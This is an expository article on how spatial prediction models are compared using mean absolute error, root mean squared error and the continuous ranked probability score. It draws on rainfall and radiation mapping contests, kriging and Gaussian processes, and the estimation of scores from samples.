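# Comparing spatial prediction models by mean absolute error and the continuous ranked probability score

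## What a spatial prediction model produces and how it is tested

Spatial prediction estimates a quantity such as rainfall, temperature or background radiation at unmeasured places, using measurements from other places. People usually choose between prediction methods by hiding some of the measurements, predicting them and scoring the predictions. Two common scores are computed from a single best guess for each place. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the errors, and the root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is computed from the whole range of possible values that a model predicts for a place, with their probabilities. All three are in the units of the data, and lower is better.

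*Spatial Interpolation Comparison 97*, by Dubois, describes a 1997 spatial prediction contest that used rainfall measured at 467 Swiss stations on 8 May 1986. The organisers drew 100 stations at random, gave contestants their positions and readings, and asked for the rainfall at the other 367. Contestants also received a grid of ground elevations with cells about 1 km across. The 100 readings ranged from 1 mm to 58.5 mm, with a mean of 18 mm and a standard deviation of nearly 12 mm. A contestant could have predicted 18 mm at all 367 stations without using the positions or elevations, so a useful method has to be more accurate than that.

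Spatial correlation makes it possible to do better, because readings close together tend to be more alike than readings far apart. Geographers call this Tobler's law. The similarity fades with distance at a rate that varies by quantity and from day to day, so a method has to learn that rate from the data or assume it.

### Kriging and the Gaussian process

Kriging predicts the value at a new place as a weighted average of nearby observations, with weights that come from a model of spatial correlation. To build that model, an analyst calculates how much readings from pairs of gauges differ at each distance apart, then fits a smooth curve, called the variogram, to the results.

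The arithmetic is easiest with one gauge. Suppose the field has mean m and standard deviation σ everywhere, the gauge reads y, and the correlation between the gauge and the new place is ρ. Kriging then gives

prediction = m + ρ(y − m), variance = σ²(1 − ρ²).

If m = 18 mm and σ = 12 mm, roughly the Swiss figures, and a gauge reads 40 mm, then the prediction at a nearby place where ρ is 0.8 is 35.6 mm, with a standard deviation of 7.2 mm. Farther away, where ρ is 0.2, the prediction is closer to m, at 22.4 mm, and the standard deviation is 11.8 mm, almost what it would be with no gauge.

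With several gauges the prediction is m + w₁(y₁ − m) + … + wₙ(yₙ − m). The weights solve a set of linear equations, Cw = c, in which C holds the covariances between the gauges and c holds the covariances between each gauge and the new place. The variance is σ² − (w₁c₁ + … + wₙcₙ). Because the equations include C, kriging gives less weight to gauges that are highly correlated with one another. In the nearby example, a second gauge that also has a correlation of 0.8 with the new place lowers the standard deviation only from 7.2 to 7.0 mm if it stands beside the first gauge and the two have a correlation of 0.95, but to 5.4 mm if it stands on the other side of the new place and the two have a correlation of 0.6.

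Kriging gives a mean and a variance at every location. Once the analyst has chosen a correlation model, the variance depends only on where the gauges are, not on their readings. The prediction at a given location is therefore equally uncertain whether the nearest gauge stayed dry or recorded a cloudburst.

Turning a mean and a variance into a probability distribution requires an assumption about its shape, which a Gaussian process provides. Heaton, Datta and colleagues (2017), in *A Case Study Competition among Methods for Analyzing Large Spatial Data*, define a Gaussian process as a random surface whose values at any finite set of locations jointly follow a normal distribution, with one function for the mean and another for the covariance between two locations. Under that assumption, the unknown value has a normal distribution with the kriging mean and variance. For the nearby prediction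 of 35.6 mm, this gives a 90% interval from about 24 to 47 mm. Castruccio (2026), in *Re-entering Thirty Years of Spatial Prediction Contests and Designing the Next*, gives the standard result that kriging is the optimal predictor on a Gaussian field with known covariance.

Rain, however, is not Gaussian. If the gauge in the example had read 1 mm, the nearby prediction would be 4.4 mm with the same standard deviation of 7.2 mm, and a Gaussian distribution with those values puts 27% of its probability below zero. To deal with this in an experiment with Alpine rain, Castruccio used past records to estimate each grid cell's chance of a dry day and the spread of amounts on wet days. He converted the rain to a hidden Gaussian scale, kriged on that scale, and converted the results back.

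### Point forecasts and predictive distributions

A point forecast is a single predicted value for one place. Inverse distance weighting, one of the oldest methods, produces only point forecasts. It averages the nearby readings with weights that shrink as some power of the distance. Pebesma, Dubois and Cornford write in *The challenge of real-time automatic mapping for environmental monitoring network management* that advanced models struggle to beat a well-tuned version of it by much on fields with simple correlation and little noise. But because it has no probability model, it can't estimate how far off a prediction might be. They give the example of an official who needs such an estimate to decide, from interpolated radiation levels after an accident, how large an area to evacuate.

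That official needs a predictive distribution, which gives the possible values at one place and their probabilities under the model. Pebesma and colleagues write it as F(c), the probability that the unknown value lies below c given all the observations. One can use F to map the probability of exceeding a danger level, or use its inverse to map the value that the quantity has, for example, a 97.5% chance of staying below. They caution that a 10% probability of exceeding a critical level somewhere does not mean that the level is exceeded there 10% of the time.

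Software delivers predictive distributions in several forms. A Gaussian process gives a formula, since a mean and a variance fully determine a normal distribution. Other methods give quantiles, the values below which the outcome should fall with stated probabilities. Generative models give samples, which are random draws from the distribution. Castruccio ran 25 methods on the data of past contests and converted their predictions to a common format of 19 quantiles, at 5%, 10% and so on up to 95%. For kriging, he computed the quantiles from the kriging variance. For random forests, which average many decision trees, he used a variant that estimates quantiles directly. For diffusion models, which turn random noise into draws step by step, he took 50 samples at each location. Inverse distance weighting was the only method without quantiles.

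A modeller can turn a distribution into a point forecast simply by taking its mean or median. The two differ when the distribution is lopsided, and the choice then affects the score. To turn a point forecast into a distribution, the modeller needs further data or assumptions about the errors.

The textbook chapter *Geostatistical prediction* distinguishes marginal predictions, which give a separate distribution for each location, from joint predictions, which also include the correlation between locations. Predicting the distribution of total rain over a valley requires joint predictions, because errors at neighbouring locations tend to go in the same direction instead of cancelling. MAE, RMSE and the ordinary CRPS score each location separately.

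### Test locations and measurement noise

A test location is a place whose measured value the organiser withholds from the model and uses only for scoring. Scoring at test locations is attractive because it can be applied to any model, however the model works inside. Bradley, Cressie and Shi (2016), in *A comparison of spatial predictors when datasets could be very large*, treat each predictor as an algorithm that processes data, whether or not it contains any randomness, and compare them all on carbon dioxide measurements withheld from a satellite dataset.

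The withheld values are measurements, though, and a measurement is not quite the thing it measures. In the Swiss data, Dubois reports, readings between 0.1 and 1 mm were often due to condensation. Geostatistical models therefore split a reading into two parts:

reading = underlying surface + measurement error,

where the errors have mean zero and are independent from one gauge to the next. Real variation over very short distances, such as a shower narrower than the gap between gauges, looks much the same in the data, because it too makes close neighbours disagree. Geostatisticians use the word nugget for this part of the variance, which does not fade even between close neighbours. A model that leaves out the fine-scale part can produce a surface that is too smooth and, as Sainsbury-Dale, Zammit-Mangion and Cressie (2021), in *Modelling Big, Heterogeneous, Non-Gaussian Spatial and Spatio-Temporal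 Data using FRK*, warn, predictions that are too optimistic.

A hydrologist usually wants to predict the surface without the gauge's errors. But if the score compares predictions with readings, the predictive distribution must describe readings, so its variance must be the variance of the surface plus the variance of the noise. If a model's uncertainty about the surface has a standard deviation of 3 mm and the gauge error has a standard deviation of 4 mm, readings will scatter around the forecast with a standard deviation of 5 mm, because the variances add (9 + 16 = 25). A modeller who submits the 90% interval for the surface, 4.9 mm either side of the forecast, will find only about 68% of the readings inside it, even though the model is correct.

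MAE and RMSE cannot detect this mistake because adding the noise widens the distribution but leaves its centre unchanged or very nearly so, as *Geostatistical prediction* notes for the nugget. The CRPS gets worse, on average, when the noise is missing. Two teams with the same model could therefore tie on MAE but differ on the CRPS only because one predicted the surface and the other predicted the readings. With simulated data, an organiser knows the surface and can score forecasts against it directly, in which case the forecasts should leave out the noise.

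### The contests

Much of the evidence comparing spatial models comes from contests in which the organisers withheld the test values until the entries were submitted. The table lists the tasks most relevant to comparing scores. The KAUST figures are for one field.

| Contest | Quantity | Locations given | Test locations | Score used for ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIC97 | daily rainfall, Switzerland | 100 | 367 | RMSE (applied later) |
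| SIC2004 | gamma dose rate, Germany | 200 | 808 | MAE |
| Heaton and colleagues | land-surface temperature from satellite | 105,569 | 42,740 | several, CRPS included |
| KAUST, first | simulated fields | 90,000 | 10,000 | RMSE |
| KAUST, second | simulated fields | 90,000 or 45,000 | 10,000 or 5,000 | RMSE |

The Swiss contest, SIC97, began on a mailing list for geostatisticians and was backed by a European programme for monitoring radioactivity. Rainfall was a sensible stand-in for radioactivity because rain is the main factor in how much radioactive material settles on the ground after a release. Dubois asked participants to report their RMSE, mean absolute and relative errors, and bias, among other things, and to discuss how easily their methods could run unattended. The organisers deliberately named no winner. The ranking by RMSE comes from Castruccio, who recovered the scores of fifteen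 entries from the published papers.

SIC2004 was designed to test algorithms that could run unattended. Participants designed their algorithms on earlier daily readings from the German radiation network and then applied them to a new day (Dubois 2005, *SIC2004*). The data for that day had a routine version and an emergency version with a simulated release of radioactivity in one corner of the map. In the emergency version, nine stations exceeded 600 nanosieverts per hour, and seven of them were test locations. The organisers ranked participants by MAE but also published RMSE and correlation. Pebesma and colleagues later listed among the lessons of the exercise that it had used only average performance criteria and had not considered predictive distributions.

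By the time of the satellite comparison, computing had become part of the problem. The memory needed for an exact Gaussian process grows with the square of the number of observations, and the computing time grows with the cube. For 105,569 pixels, the covariance matrix alone has about 11 billion entries, which take up 89 gigabytes in double precision. Heaton and colleagues invited groups that specialised in different ways of reducing these demands to fit the same temperature image and a simulated field on the same grid. The test pixels were those that clouds had covered on a different day, so they lay together in large gaps, whereas the test locations in the other contests were scattered among the observations. Each group had to supply predictions with either intervals or standard errors, so the organisers could report the CRPS, interval scores and coverage as well as MAE and RMSE.

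King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia ran its contests for a related reason. According to KAUST (2021), researchers had mostly tested their approximations on small and medium datasets, because they could compute the exact answer only for those. The university had software that could simulate very large fields from a known model. Its first contest included prediction on sixteen Gaussian fields, eight of them with added noise, and on non-Gaussian fields. The second, which KAUST (2022) hosted on the data science site Kaggle, added pairs of related variables and fields whose mean or covariance changes across the map. It ranked teams by their RMSE averaged over the datasets. In the third, KAUST (2023) asked for confidence and prediction intervals instead of point predictions.

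### Terms for judging a distribution

Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 30% of the places given a 30% chance of more than 20 mm of rain should get that much. Sharpness is how narrow the predictive distributions are. Coverage is the share of observed values that fall inside a prediction interval, which should be close to 90% for a 90% interval. A replicate is a separate instance of the whole prediction task, such as another simulated field or another day of rain.

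The Swiss contest had one replicate, while Castruccio's Alpine experiment had 983, one for each wet day from 2021 to 2025. If two models make predictions for the same places and one has the lower MAE, will it also have the lower CRPS, and how many places or days are needed to be sure either way?

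## What mean absolute error and root mean squared error reward

Suppose a model's point forecasts at n test locations are x₁, …, xₙ, and the gauges there read y₁, …, yₙ. Then

MAE = (|x₁ − y₁| + … + |xₙ − yₙ|) / n

RMSE = √( ((x₁ − y₁)² + … + (xₙ − yₙ)²) / n ).

Errors of 1, 1 and 7 mm give an MAE of 3 mm and an RMSE of about 4.1 mm. The RMSE is never smaller than the MAE, and the two are equal only when every error has the same size. Taking the square root of the average squared error converts it to millimetres without changing how models rank on a given test set, so whatever minimises the average squared error also minimises the RMSE.

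Weather researchers mostly use squared error. Gneiting (2010), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, reviewed the 2008 volumes of four meteorology journals and found 109 papers that summarised forecasts with an average score. Of these, 98 used squared error and 19 used absolute error, with some using both. The choice of error measure determines which number a forecaster should report.

### The median and the mean

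A forecaster who is unsure how much rain fell at a place has to reduce a whole predictive distribution to one number, x. Let Y be the unknown rainfall and F(x) the probability that it is at most x. If the forecaster raises x by a tiny amount δ, the absolute error grows by δ when the rain turns out to be below x and shrinks by δ when it turns out to be above. The expected absolute error therefore changes by

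δF(x) − δ(1 − F(x)) = δ(2F(x) − 1).

This is negative while F(x) is below one half, so raising the forecast lowers the expected absolute error until the forecast reaches the median, where half of the probability lies below it.

For squared error, let μ be the mean of the distribution. Then

E(Y − x)² = Var(Y) + (μ − x)².

The forecaster can't do anything about the variance, and the other term disappears when x = μ. The best forecast is the mean.

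The median depends on how much probability lies on each side of it, regardless of how far away that probability is. If the forecaster decides that the worst storm could bring 200 mm instead of 100 mm, the mean rises and the median stays the same.

The median and mean of a rainfall distribution can be far apart. Suppose a place is dry with probability 0.6, and otherwise the amount follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 5 mm, which has many light falls and a few heavy ones. The median is 0 mm, because a dry day is more likely than not, and the mean is 0.4 × 5 = 2 mm. For a forecast of x mm, the expected absolute error is x − 2 + 4e^(−x/5) and the expected squared error is 16 + (x − 2)². Over many such places, forecasting 0 mm gives an MAE of 2.00 mm and an RMSE of 4.47 mm, while forecasting 2 mm gives an MAE of 2.68 mm and an RMSE of 4.00 mm. The same model can therefore look better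 or worse depending on whether the modeller submits its median or its mean.

If every point in a 100 km² catchment has this distribution, the map with the best expected MAE shows no rain anywhere. Its total is therefore zero, although the expected total is 200,000 cubic metres. The map with the best expected RMSE has the right total but shows 2 mm everywhere, when about 60% of the catchment would be dry and only about 11% would get between 1 and 3 mm. Neither map resembles real rainfall. A forecast that gave the full distribution would describe both the dry places and the heavy falls, and its expected CRPS would be 1.60 mm.

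Predicting the mean, which minimizes squared error, generally produces a smooth map. For instance, when kriging uses a single gauge, the day-to-day standard deviation of its predictions is only ρσ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rain and ρ is its correlation with the gauge. Neural networks trained on squared error produce smooth maps for the same reason.

### Matching the score to the forecast

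Gneiting's paper gives a general definition of the match between a score and a target. Let S(x, y) be the score of the forecast x when the outcome is y, with lower values better, and let T be some feature of a distribution, such as its mean. The scoring function S is consistent for T if

E S(t, Y) ≤ E S(x, Y)

for every distribution of Y in the class under study and every forecast x, where t is the value of T for that distribution. In other words, a forecaster who reports T can't expect to do better by reporting something else. The function is strictly consistent if every other forecast is worse. Absolute error is consistent for the median and squared error for the mean.

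The absolute difference between the logarithms of forecast and outcome is also consistent for the median of a positive quantity, because taking logarithms preserves the order of the values, so the same one stays in the middle. Logarithms don't preserve the mean in this way, so a modeller who minimises the squared error of log rainfall and converts the result back to millimetres gets a forecast below the mean whenever the amount is uncertain.

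To show what happens when people ignore the match, Gneiting simulated a volatile positive quantity, meant to resemble the daily value of an asset. Each day's value was Zₜ², where Zₜ had a normal distribution with mean zero and a variance that depended on the previous day:

σₜ² = 0.20 Zₜ₋₁² + 0.75 σₜ₋₁² + 0.05.

Large values therefore tended to follow large values, and the long-run average was 1. A "statistician" knew each day's variance and forecast the true mean, σₜ². An "optimist" always forecast 5 and a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05.

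Over 100,000 forecasts, the statistician, who knew the process exactly, had a mean absolute error of 0.97, slightly worse than the 0.96 of the pessimist, who repeated the same tiny number every day. The statistician did much better in squared error, with 5.07 against the pessimist's 7.61. The optimist came last on both measures, with an absolute error of 4.35 and a squared error of 22.73.

The statistician forecasts the mean, but the square of a normal variable has a very skewed distribution, with about 68% of values below the mean. The statistician's forecast is therefore too high on about two days in three. The pessimist's forecast is too low on most days, but usually not by much.

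Knowledge of the process helps a forecaster under either MAE or mean squared error, provided that the forecaster knows which score will be used. When Gneiting let a forecaster with the statistician's knowledge report the true median, 0.455σₜ², the MAE fell to 0.86, about 10% below the pessimist's. The same forecasts would have a mean squared error of about 5.8, worse than the statistician's 5.07.

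Gneiting argues that anyone who requests point forecasts should either announce the score in advance or name the feature to report, and that a contest with several scores should accept a different forecast for each. The organisers of SIC2004, the German radiation contest, instead published both MAE and RMSE for a single set of predictions per entry. Modellers can also choose a point forecast that does not match the score. Castruccio used the mean of the generative models' draws as their point forecast, which suits contests ranked by RMSE better than SIC2004, which ranked by MAE.

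### Symmetric distributions and large errors

When the predictive distribution is symmetric, its mean and median are equal, so the same map is best under both scores. This is the case for kriging with a Gaussian process on untransformed data, as in many temperature maps. The two scores then differ only in how much weight they give to large errors.

The MAE and RMSE rank models identically if each model's errors are normal, with mean zero and the same spread everywhere, because the RMSE is then about 1.25 times the MAE for every model. But spatial models are usually more accurate near the observations than far from them. Suppose two models have normal errors with mean zero. The first model's errors have a standard deviation of 3 °C everywhere, and the second's have a standard deviation of 1 °C at the 80% of test locations near a station and 6.5 °C at the rest. The second model has a much lower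 MAE (1.68 °C against 2.39 °C) but a slightly higher RMSE (3.04 °C against 3.00 °C).

Something similar happened with the satellite temperatures, whose test pixels lay in large cloud gaps. Three of Castruccio's entries had a lower RMSE than the best entry in the original comparison, but only one also had a lower MAE. That entry was a graph neural network, which passes information between neighbouring pixels. The other two were a pretrained model called TabICL and a form of kriging with a varying mean. Their leads in RMSE were only 3.1% and 0.7%, well within the sampling noise, so the reversal doesn't prove that either model is better or worse. But it shows that two point scores can disagree on the same predictions. The pixels deepest in the gaps, more than seven grid cells from an observed pixel, were a fifth of the test pixels and accounted for about two fifths of the squared error.

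How much a large error should count depends on the forecast's users. *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (Taggart, 2022) describes how this question arose when Australia's Bureau of Meteorology compared its forecasters with an automated system. The bureau had been asking for daily maximum temperatures without specifying whether it wanted a mean, a median or something else. Anecdotal evidence suggested that the public didn't mind errors of about 1 °C but did mind errors of 4 or 5 °C, and that beyond some point a forecast was simply bad, so an error of 9 °C was not much worse than one of 8 °C.

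The team derived two preferences from this. They preferred five errors of 1 °C to four perfect forecasts and one error of 4 °C, and they preferred a 9 °C error followed by a perfect forecast to errors of 8 °C and 4 °C. As the table shows, MAE violates the first preference and mean squared error violates the second.

| Errors (°C) | MAE | Mean squared error | Mean Huber loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| five errors of 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
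| four of 0 and one of 4 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| one of 9 and one of 0 | 4.5 | 40.5 | 11.25 |
| one of 8 and one of 4 | 6.0 | 40.0 | 13.5 |

The bureau chose Huber loss, which equals ½e² for an error e no larger than a threshold a, and a|e| − ½a² for a larger one. With a = 3 °C, it satisfies both preferences. In the rain example, with a threshold of 3 mm, the forecast that minimizes its expected value is about 1.1 mm, between the median of 0 and the mean of 2 mm. A drawback is that users have to know the threshold to interpret the score, and the bureau based its threshold on impressions of what the public would tolerate.

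### The simulated release in SIC2004

The emergency version of SIC2004 shows that a model can have a low MAE despite large errors at a small number of locations. The simulated release produced a few readings that Dubois describes as roughly ten times the background. Nine stations recorded more than 600 nanosieverts per hour, but participants saw only two of those readings because the other seven stations were test locations.

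Missing all seven stations in the release raises MAE surprisingly little. An invented map that is wrong by 10 units at 801 stations and by 800 units at those seven has an MAE of 16.8. A second invented map shows the release but makes it too wide, with errors of 200 units at the seven stations and at 30 of their neighbours, and errors of 10 units elsewhere. Its MAE is 18.7, so it ranks below the map that missed the release. By RMSE, the second map is much better, at 43.9 against 75.1 for the first.

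Castruccio's entries differed in a similar way. TabPFN, a pretrained model for tabular data, would have come second by MAE, 8.8% behind the winner. But at the seven stations, where every reading was over 600 nanosieverts per hour, it predicted at most about a fifth of the measured dose rate, so its predictions were too low by at least about 480. The Vecchia Gaussian process, which uses a fast approximation for large datasets, would also have come second if entered on its own, 1.9% behind the winner. It spread the high readings of the two known stations over their surroundings and predicted values of the right order of magnitude at the seven stations. The two maps have similar MAEs, but only the Vecchia map would help an official decide whom to evacuate.

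Tuning produced a more extreme case. Castruccio chose each method's settings by hiding some of the 200 known stations, predicting their values from the rest, and minimizing the MAE. The release had reached almost none of those stations, and the settings selected for ordinary kriging made it predict the same value everywhere. That constant map would still have placed 23rd or better among 32 entries.

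A sensible model can produce such a map because the median minimizes expected absolute error. If a model gives a location a 10% chance of a reading of 1,000 and a 90% chance of the background level of 100, the median is 100. With only two high readings to go on, the model may well give most locations near the release similar probabilities, and the background level is then the best forecast by absolute error at each of them. The mean, 190, is higher but would not alarm anyone either. The official needs to know about the 10% chance of a high reading, which neither the median nor the mean conveys.

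Castruccio's results don't establish which of the two models is better. Relative to the winner's score, the 95% interval for TabPFN's score runs from 39.5% lower to 75.7% higher, and the interval for the Vecchia process runs from 26.9% lower to 37.2% higher. The Vecchia result also depends heavily on how the software estimates the covariance. A closely related Gaussian process with a different trend and fitting method did far worse, and the remaining kriging and Gaussian process entries placed between 14th and 23rd.

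Ranking by RMSE would have penalized the flat maps, but the result would have depended mostly on seven readings, so a method could have won by being lucky in one corner of Germany on one simulated day. In the invented map that misses the release, those seven stations account for 98% of the squared error and 41% of the absolute error.

The original contest showed the same tension. Dubois reports that the correlation between predicted and true values was between 0.70 and 0.80 for almost all algorithms in the routine version, but ranged from 0.02 to 0.86 in the emergency version, with most entries below 0.50. The few excellent results all came from machine learning, but Dubois also complained that such algorithms raised too many false alarms. The winner by MAE was a general regression neural network, which predicts a weighted average of the observations and has one setting, the width of the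 averaging window. In *Spatial Prediction of Radioactivity using General Regression Neural Network*, Timonin and Savelieva (2005) name "high smoothing" among the main drawbacks of their own method.

According to *Introduction to the Spatial Interpolation Comparison (SIC) 2004 Exercise* (Dubois and Galmarini, 2005), participants were supposed to minimise their errors and make their algorithms suitable for decisions in an emergency. MAE measured only the errors. Pebesma and colleagues later pointed out that the contest had not scored the predicted area above a cut-off level, which is closer to what an evacuation order depends on.

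### The case for point scores

Despite these problems, MAE is still worth reporting because many users need a single map, and MAE measures its error. A newspaper prints one maximum temperature for each city, and a simple flood model takes one rainfall value per grid cell. Gneiting, who would prefer all forecasts to be probabilistic, accepts that decision making, market mechanisms, reporting requirements and tradition often call for a single number.

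MAE is also easy to interpret. An MAE of 2 mm means that the map is off by 2 mm on average. An RMSE of 4.47 mm is harder to interpret. In the rain example, a forecast that is exactly right at 60% of places has this RMSE.

The strongest practical argument for point scores is that they can be applied to anything that produces a number. Inverse distance weighting has no predictive distribution, but its predictions can be scored by MAE, and so can a person's estimates. In the Swiss rainfall contest, the statistician Marc Genton looked at the 100 readings and used his knowledge of the country's topography to estimate the other 367 values by eye. Castruccio found that Genton's estimates had a lower RMSE than those of a random forest run on the same data in 2026.

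## How the continuous ranked probability score is defined and computed

A gauge records one number, while a predictive distribution covers many. To compare them, the continuous ranked probability score represents both as curves. The forecast's curve is F(x), the predicted probability that the rain is at most x. The observation's curve is a step, s(x), which is 0 below the observed value y and 1 from y upwards. It is the curve of a forecaster who knew the answer. The score is the area under the squared gap between the two curves:

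CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − s(x))² dx.

The score is in millimetres, like x, because the gap is a difference between probabilities and has no units. It is zero only if the forecast puts all its probability on the observed value. A model's CRPS on a test set is its average score over the test locations.

Suppose a model gives probabilities of one third each to 0, 2 and 7 mm, and the gauge reads 3 mm. Then F is 1/3 between 0 and 2 mm, 2/3 between 2 and 7 mm, and 1 above 7 mm. The gap between the curves is 1/3 over the first 2 mm, 2/3 over the next 1 mm and 1/3 over the last 4 mm. The score is the sum of the squared gaps, each multiplied by its width, which is 2 × 1/9 + 1 × 4/9 + 4 × 1/9, or about 1.11 mm.

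Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit the definition of the CRPS to a 1976 paper by Matheson and Winkler. Much of the score's later use in statistics draws on Gneiting and Raftery (2004), *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, a report that became a widely cited article in 2007. Gneiting and Raftery point out that rainfall forecasts often assign positive probability to exactly zero rain, which makes scores based on probability densities awkward to use. The CRPS works for these forecasts without modification because it needs only the cumulative distribution function F.

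### Three equivalent forms

For a single threshold of 10 mm, F(10) is the forecast probability that the rain will not exceed 10 mm, and s(10) is 1 if it does not and 0 if it does. The squared difference between them is the Brier score, a standard score for forecasts of yes-or-no events since 1950. A forecast that gives an 80% chance of at most 10 mm scores 0.04 if that happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. The CRPS is the Brier score integrated over all thresholds. It is named as the continuous version of the older ranked probability score, which adds up Brier scores over a finite number of ordered categories, such as dry, light and heavy rain.

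The score can also be written in terms of quantiles. Let q(α) be the value that the rain should stay below with probability α. The quantile loss is α for each millimetre by which the rain exceeds q(α), and 1 − α for each millimetre by which it falls short. At level 0.9, rain 10 mm above the quantile costs 9 and rain 10 mm below it costs 1. The best value to report is then the 90% quantile, for the same reason that the median is best under absolute error. If L(α) is the loss at level α, then

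CRPS(F, y) = 2 ∫ L(α) dα, with α running from 0 to 1.

The integral needs the factor of 2 because the loss at level 0.5 is half the absolute error. *Ensemble forecasts*, a documentation page for the Python forecast-scoring package scoringrules, omits the factor from this integral but includes it in the formula for a finite set of values.

The most useful form for comparing the CRPS with the MAE involves two independent random draws from the predictive distribution, X and X′:

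CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|.

The first term is the average distance between a draw and the observed value. The second is half the average distance between two draws, which measures the forecast's spread. In the three-value example, the distances to the reading are 3, 1 and 4 mm, so the first term is 2.67 mm. Two draws differ by 3.11 mm on average, counting the times when they are equal, so the second term is 1.56 mm. Subtracting it from the first again gives a score of 1.11 mm.

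This agrees with the definition because the distance between two values is the length of the interval of thresholds that separate them. A threshold x separates X from y with probability F(1 − s) + (1 − F)s, and separates X from X′ with probability 2F(1 − F). Subtracting half the second probability from the first leaves F² − 2Fs + s. Since s is always 0 or 1, s = s², and the result is (F − s)². Integrating over x gives the CRPS. The argument requires a predictive distribution with a finite mean, which any realistic rainfall model has.

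If the forecast is a single value x, both draws equal x. The distance between them is zero, so the CRPS is |x − y|, the absolute error. The average CRPS of a model that gives only point forecasts is therefore its MAE. Gneiting and Raftery note that point forecasts and distributions can thus be compared directly.

### The Gaussian formula

Kriging with a Gaussian process gives a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ at each location, and for this the integral has an exact solution. Let z = (y − μ)/σ be the error in standard deviations. Then

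CRPS = σ [ z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π ],

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and φ is its density. Gneiting and Raftery give the same formula with the opposite sign, because they treat scores as rewards.

If the forecast has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 2, and the observed value is 23, then z is 1.5. The three terms in the brackets are 1.300, 0.259 and −0.564, which add up to 0.994, and multiplying by 2 gives a CRPS of 1.99. The absolute error of the mean is 3. If the standard deviation is 0.5 instead, the observed value is six standard deviations from the mean and the CRPS is 2.72. Nearly every draw then lies below 23, so the average distance from a draw to the observed value is 3, and the narrow spread reduces the score by only 0.28.

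| Standard deviation of the forecast | CRPS if 23 is observed | CRPS if 20 is observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (point forecast of 20) | 3.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 2.72 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 1.99 | 0.47 |
| 3.6 | 1.78 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 2.69 | 2.34 |

The table shows that a forecaster can't get a good score by making the distribution extremely wide, even though the formula subtracts the spread. *A Hydrologist's Guide to the CRPS*, a 2025 memo from ECMWF, the European weather forecasting centre, raises the question of whether this would work. For a very wide Gaussian, the average distance from a draw to the observation grows by about 0.80 for each unit of standard deviation, while half the average distance between two draws grows by only 0.56. For an error of 3, the best standard deviation is about 3.6, and anything wider makes the score worse.

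When the predictive distribution is correct, the observed value behaves like another draw from it, so E|X − y| averages to E|X − X′| and the expected CRPS is ½E|X − X′|. For a Gaussian this is 0.56σ, while the expected absolute error of the mean is 0.80σ. A correct Gaussian model therefore has a CRPS about 71% as large as its MAE.

The rain example, with its 60% chance of a dry day, has an exact solution too. Its distribution is F(x) = 1 − 0.4e^(−x/5), and if the gauge reads y, a forecast of this distribution has a CRPS of

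y − 3.6 + 4e^(−y/5).

On a dry day the distribution scores 0.4 mm, and a point forecast of 0 mm scores a perfect 0. On wet days the distribution averages 3.4 mm and the point forecast averages 5 mm. Over all days, the distribution averages 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 3.4 = 1.6 mm, compared with 2 mm for the point forecast.

*Estimation of the Continuous Ranked Probability Score with Limited Information* (Zamo and Naveau, 2017) lists exact formulas for several other distributions, including the gamma, log-normal and truncated normal. But many models have no formula for F and supply only samples or quantiles.

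### Computing the score from samples

Suppose a generative model supplies m random draws at a location, x₁, …, xₘ. The ordinary estimator replaces the two averages in E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′| with averages over the samples:

(1/m) Σ|xᵢ − y| − (1/(2m²)) ΣΣ|xᵢ − xⱼ|.

This is the exact CRPS of a forecast that gives each sample a probability of 1/m, but on average it overestimates the CRPS of the distribution that the samples came from. The double sum includes m pairs that match a sample with itself, and their distance is always zero. These pairs lower the estimated spread, so the estimator subtracts too little. The average excess is 1/m times ½E|X − X′|. For a calibrated forecast, ½E|X − X′| is also the expected score, so the estimator is too high by a fraction 1/m, which is 10% with 10 samples and 2% with 50.

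In the rain example, a model that supplies 10 samples from the true distribution has an expected score of 1.76 mm, instead of the 1.6 mm it would have if it supplied the full distribution. With a single sample, its expected score is 3.2 mm, which is worse than the score for forecasting no rain anywhere.

The fair estimator removes the excess by leaving out the pairs of a sample with itself, which means dividing the double sum by 2m(m − 1) instead of 2m²:

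(1/m) Σ|xᵢ − y| − (1/(2m(m − 1))) ΣΣ|xᵢ − xⱼ|.

If 0, 2 and 7 mm are random samples and the gauge reads 3 mm, the fair estimate is 0.33 mm instead of 1.11 mm. Fair estimates are right only on average, so a single one means little when there are few samples. For instance, two samples of 0 and 100 mm get a perfect score of zero for any reading between them.

The ordinary estimator also favours samples from distributions that are too narrow. Ferro demonstrates this in *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts* with the Brier score for an event that has a probability of 0.25. A forecaster who draws two samples and reports the share in which the event happens gets the best expected score by drawing from a distribution in which it never happens. The best probability to draw from is 0.17 with four samples and 0.21 with eight. Similarly, for the CRPS of a Gaussian quantity, the ordinary estimator's expected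 score is lowest when the samples' standard deviation is about 0.83 times the true one with 10 samples, and about 0.96 times with 50.

Zamo and Naveau tested both estimators on simulated forecasts with a known CRPS. At a single location, neither was very accurate, and errors of 10% could still occur with several hundred samples. Averaged over many forecasts, the fair estimator came close to the true value even with small sets of samples, while the ordinary one converged to a value that was too high. They also scored real wind forecasts for one place in France from a Canadian weather model that produces 21 forecasts at a time. The average CRPS for 2011 was about 0.75 m/s with the ordinary estimator and 0.70 m/s with the fair one, a difference of 7% for identical forecasts.

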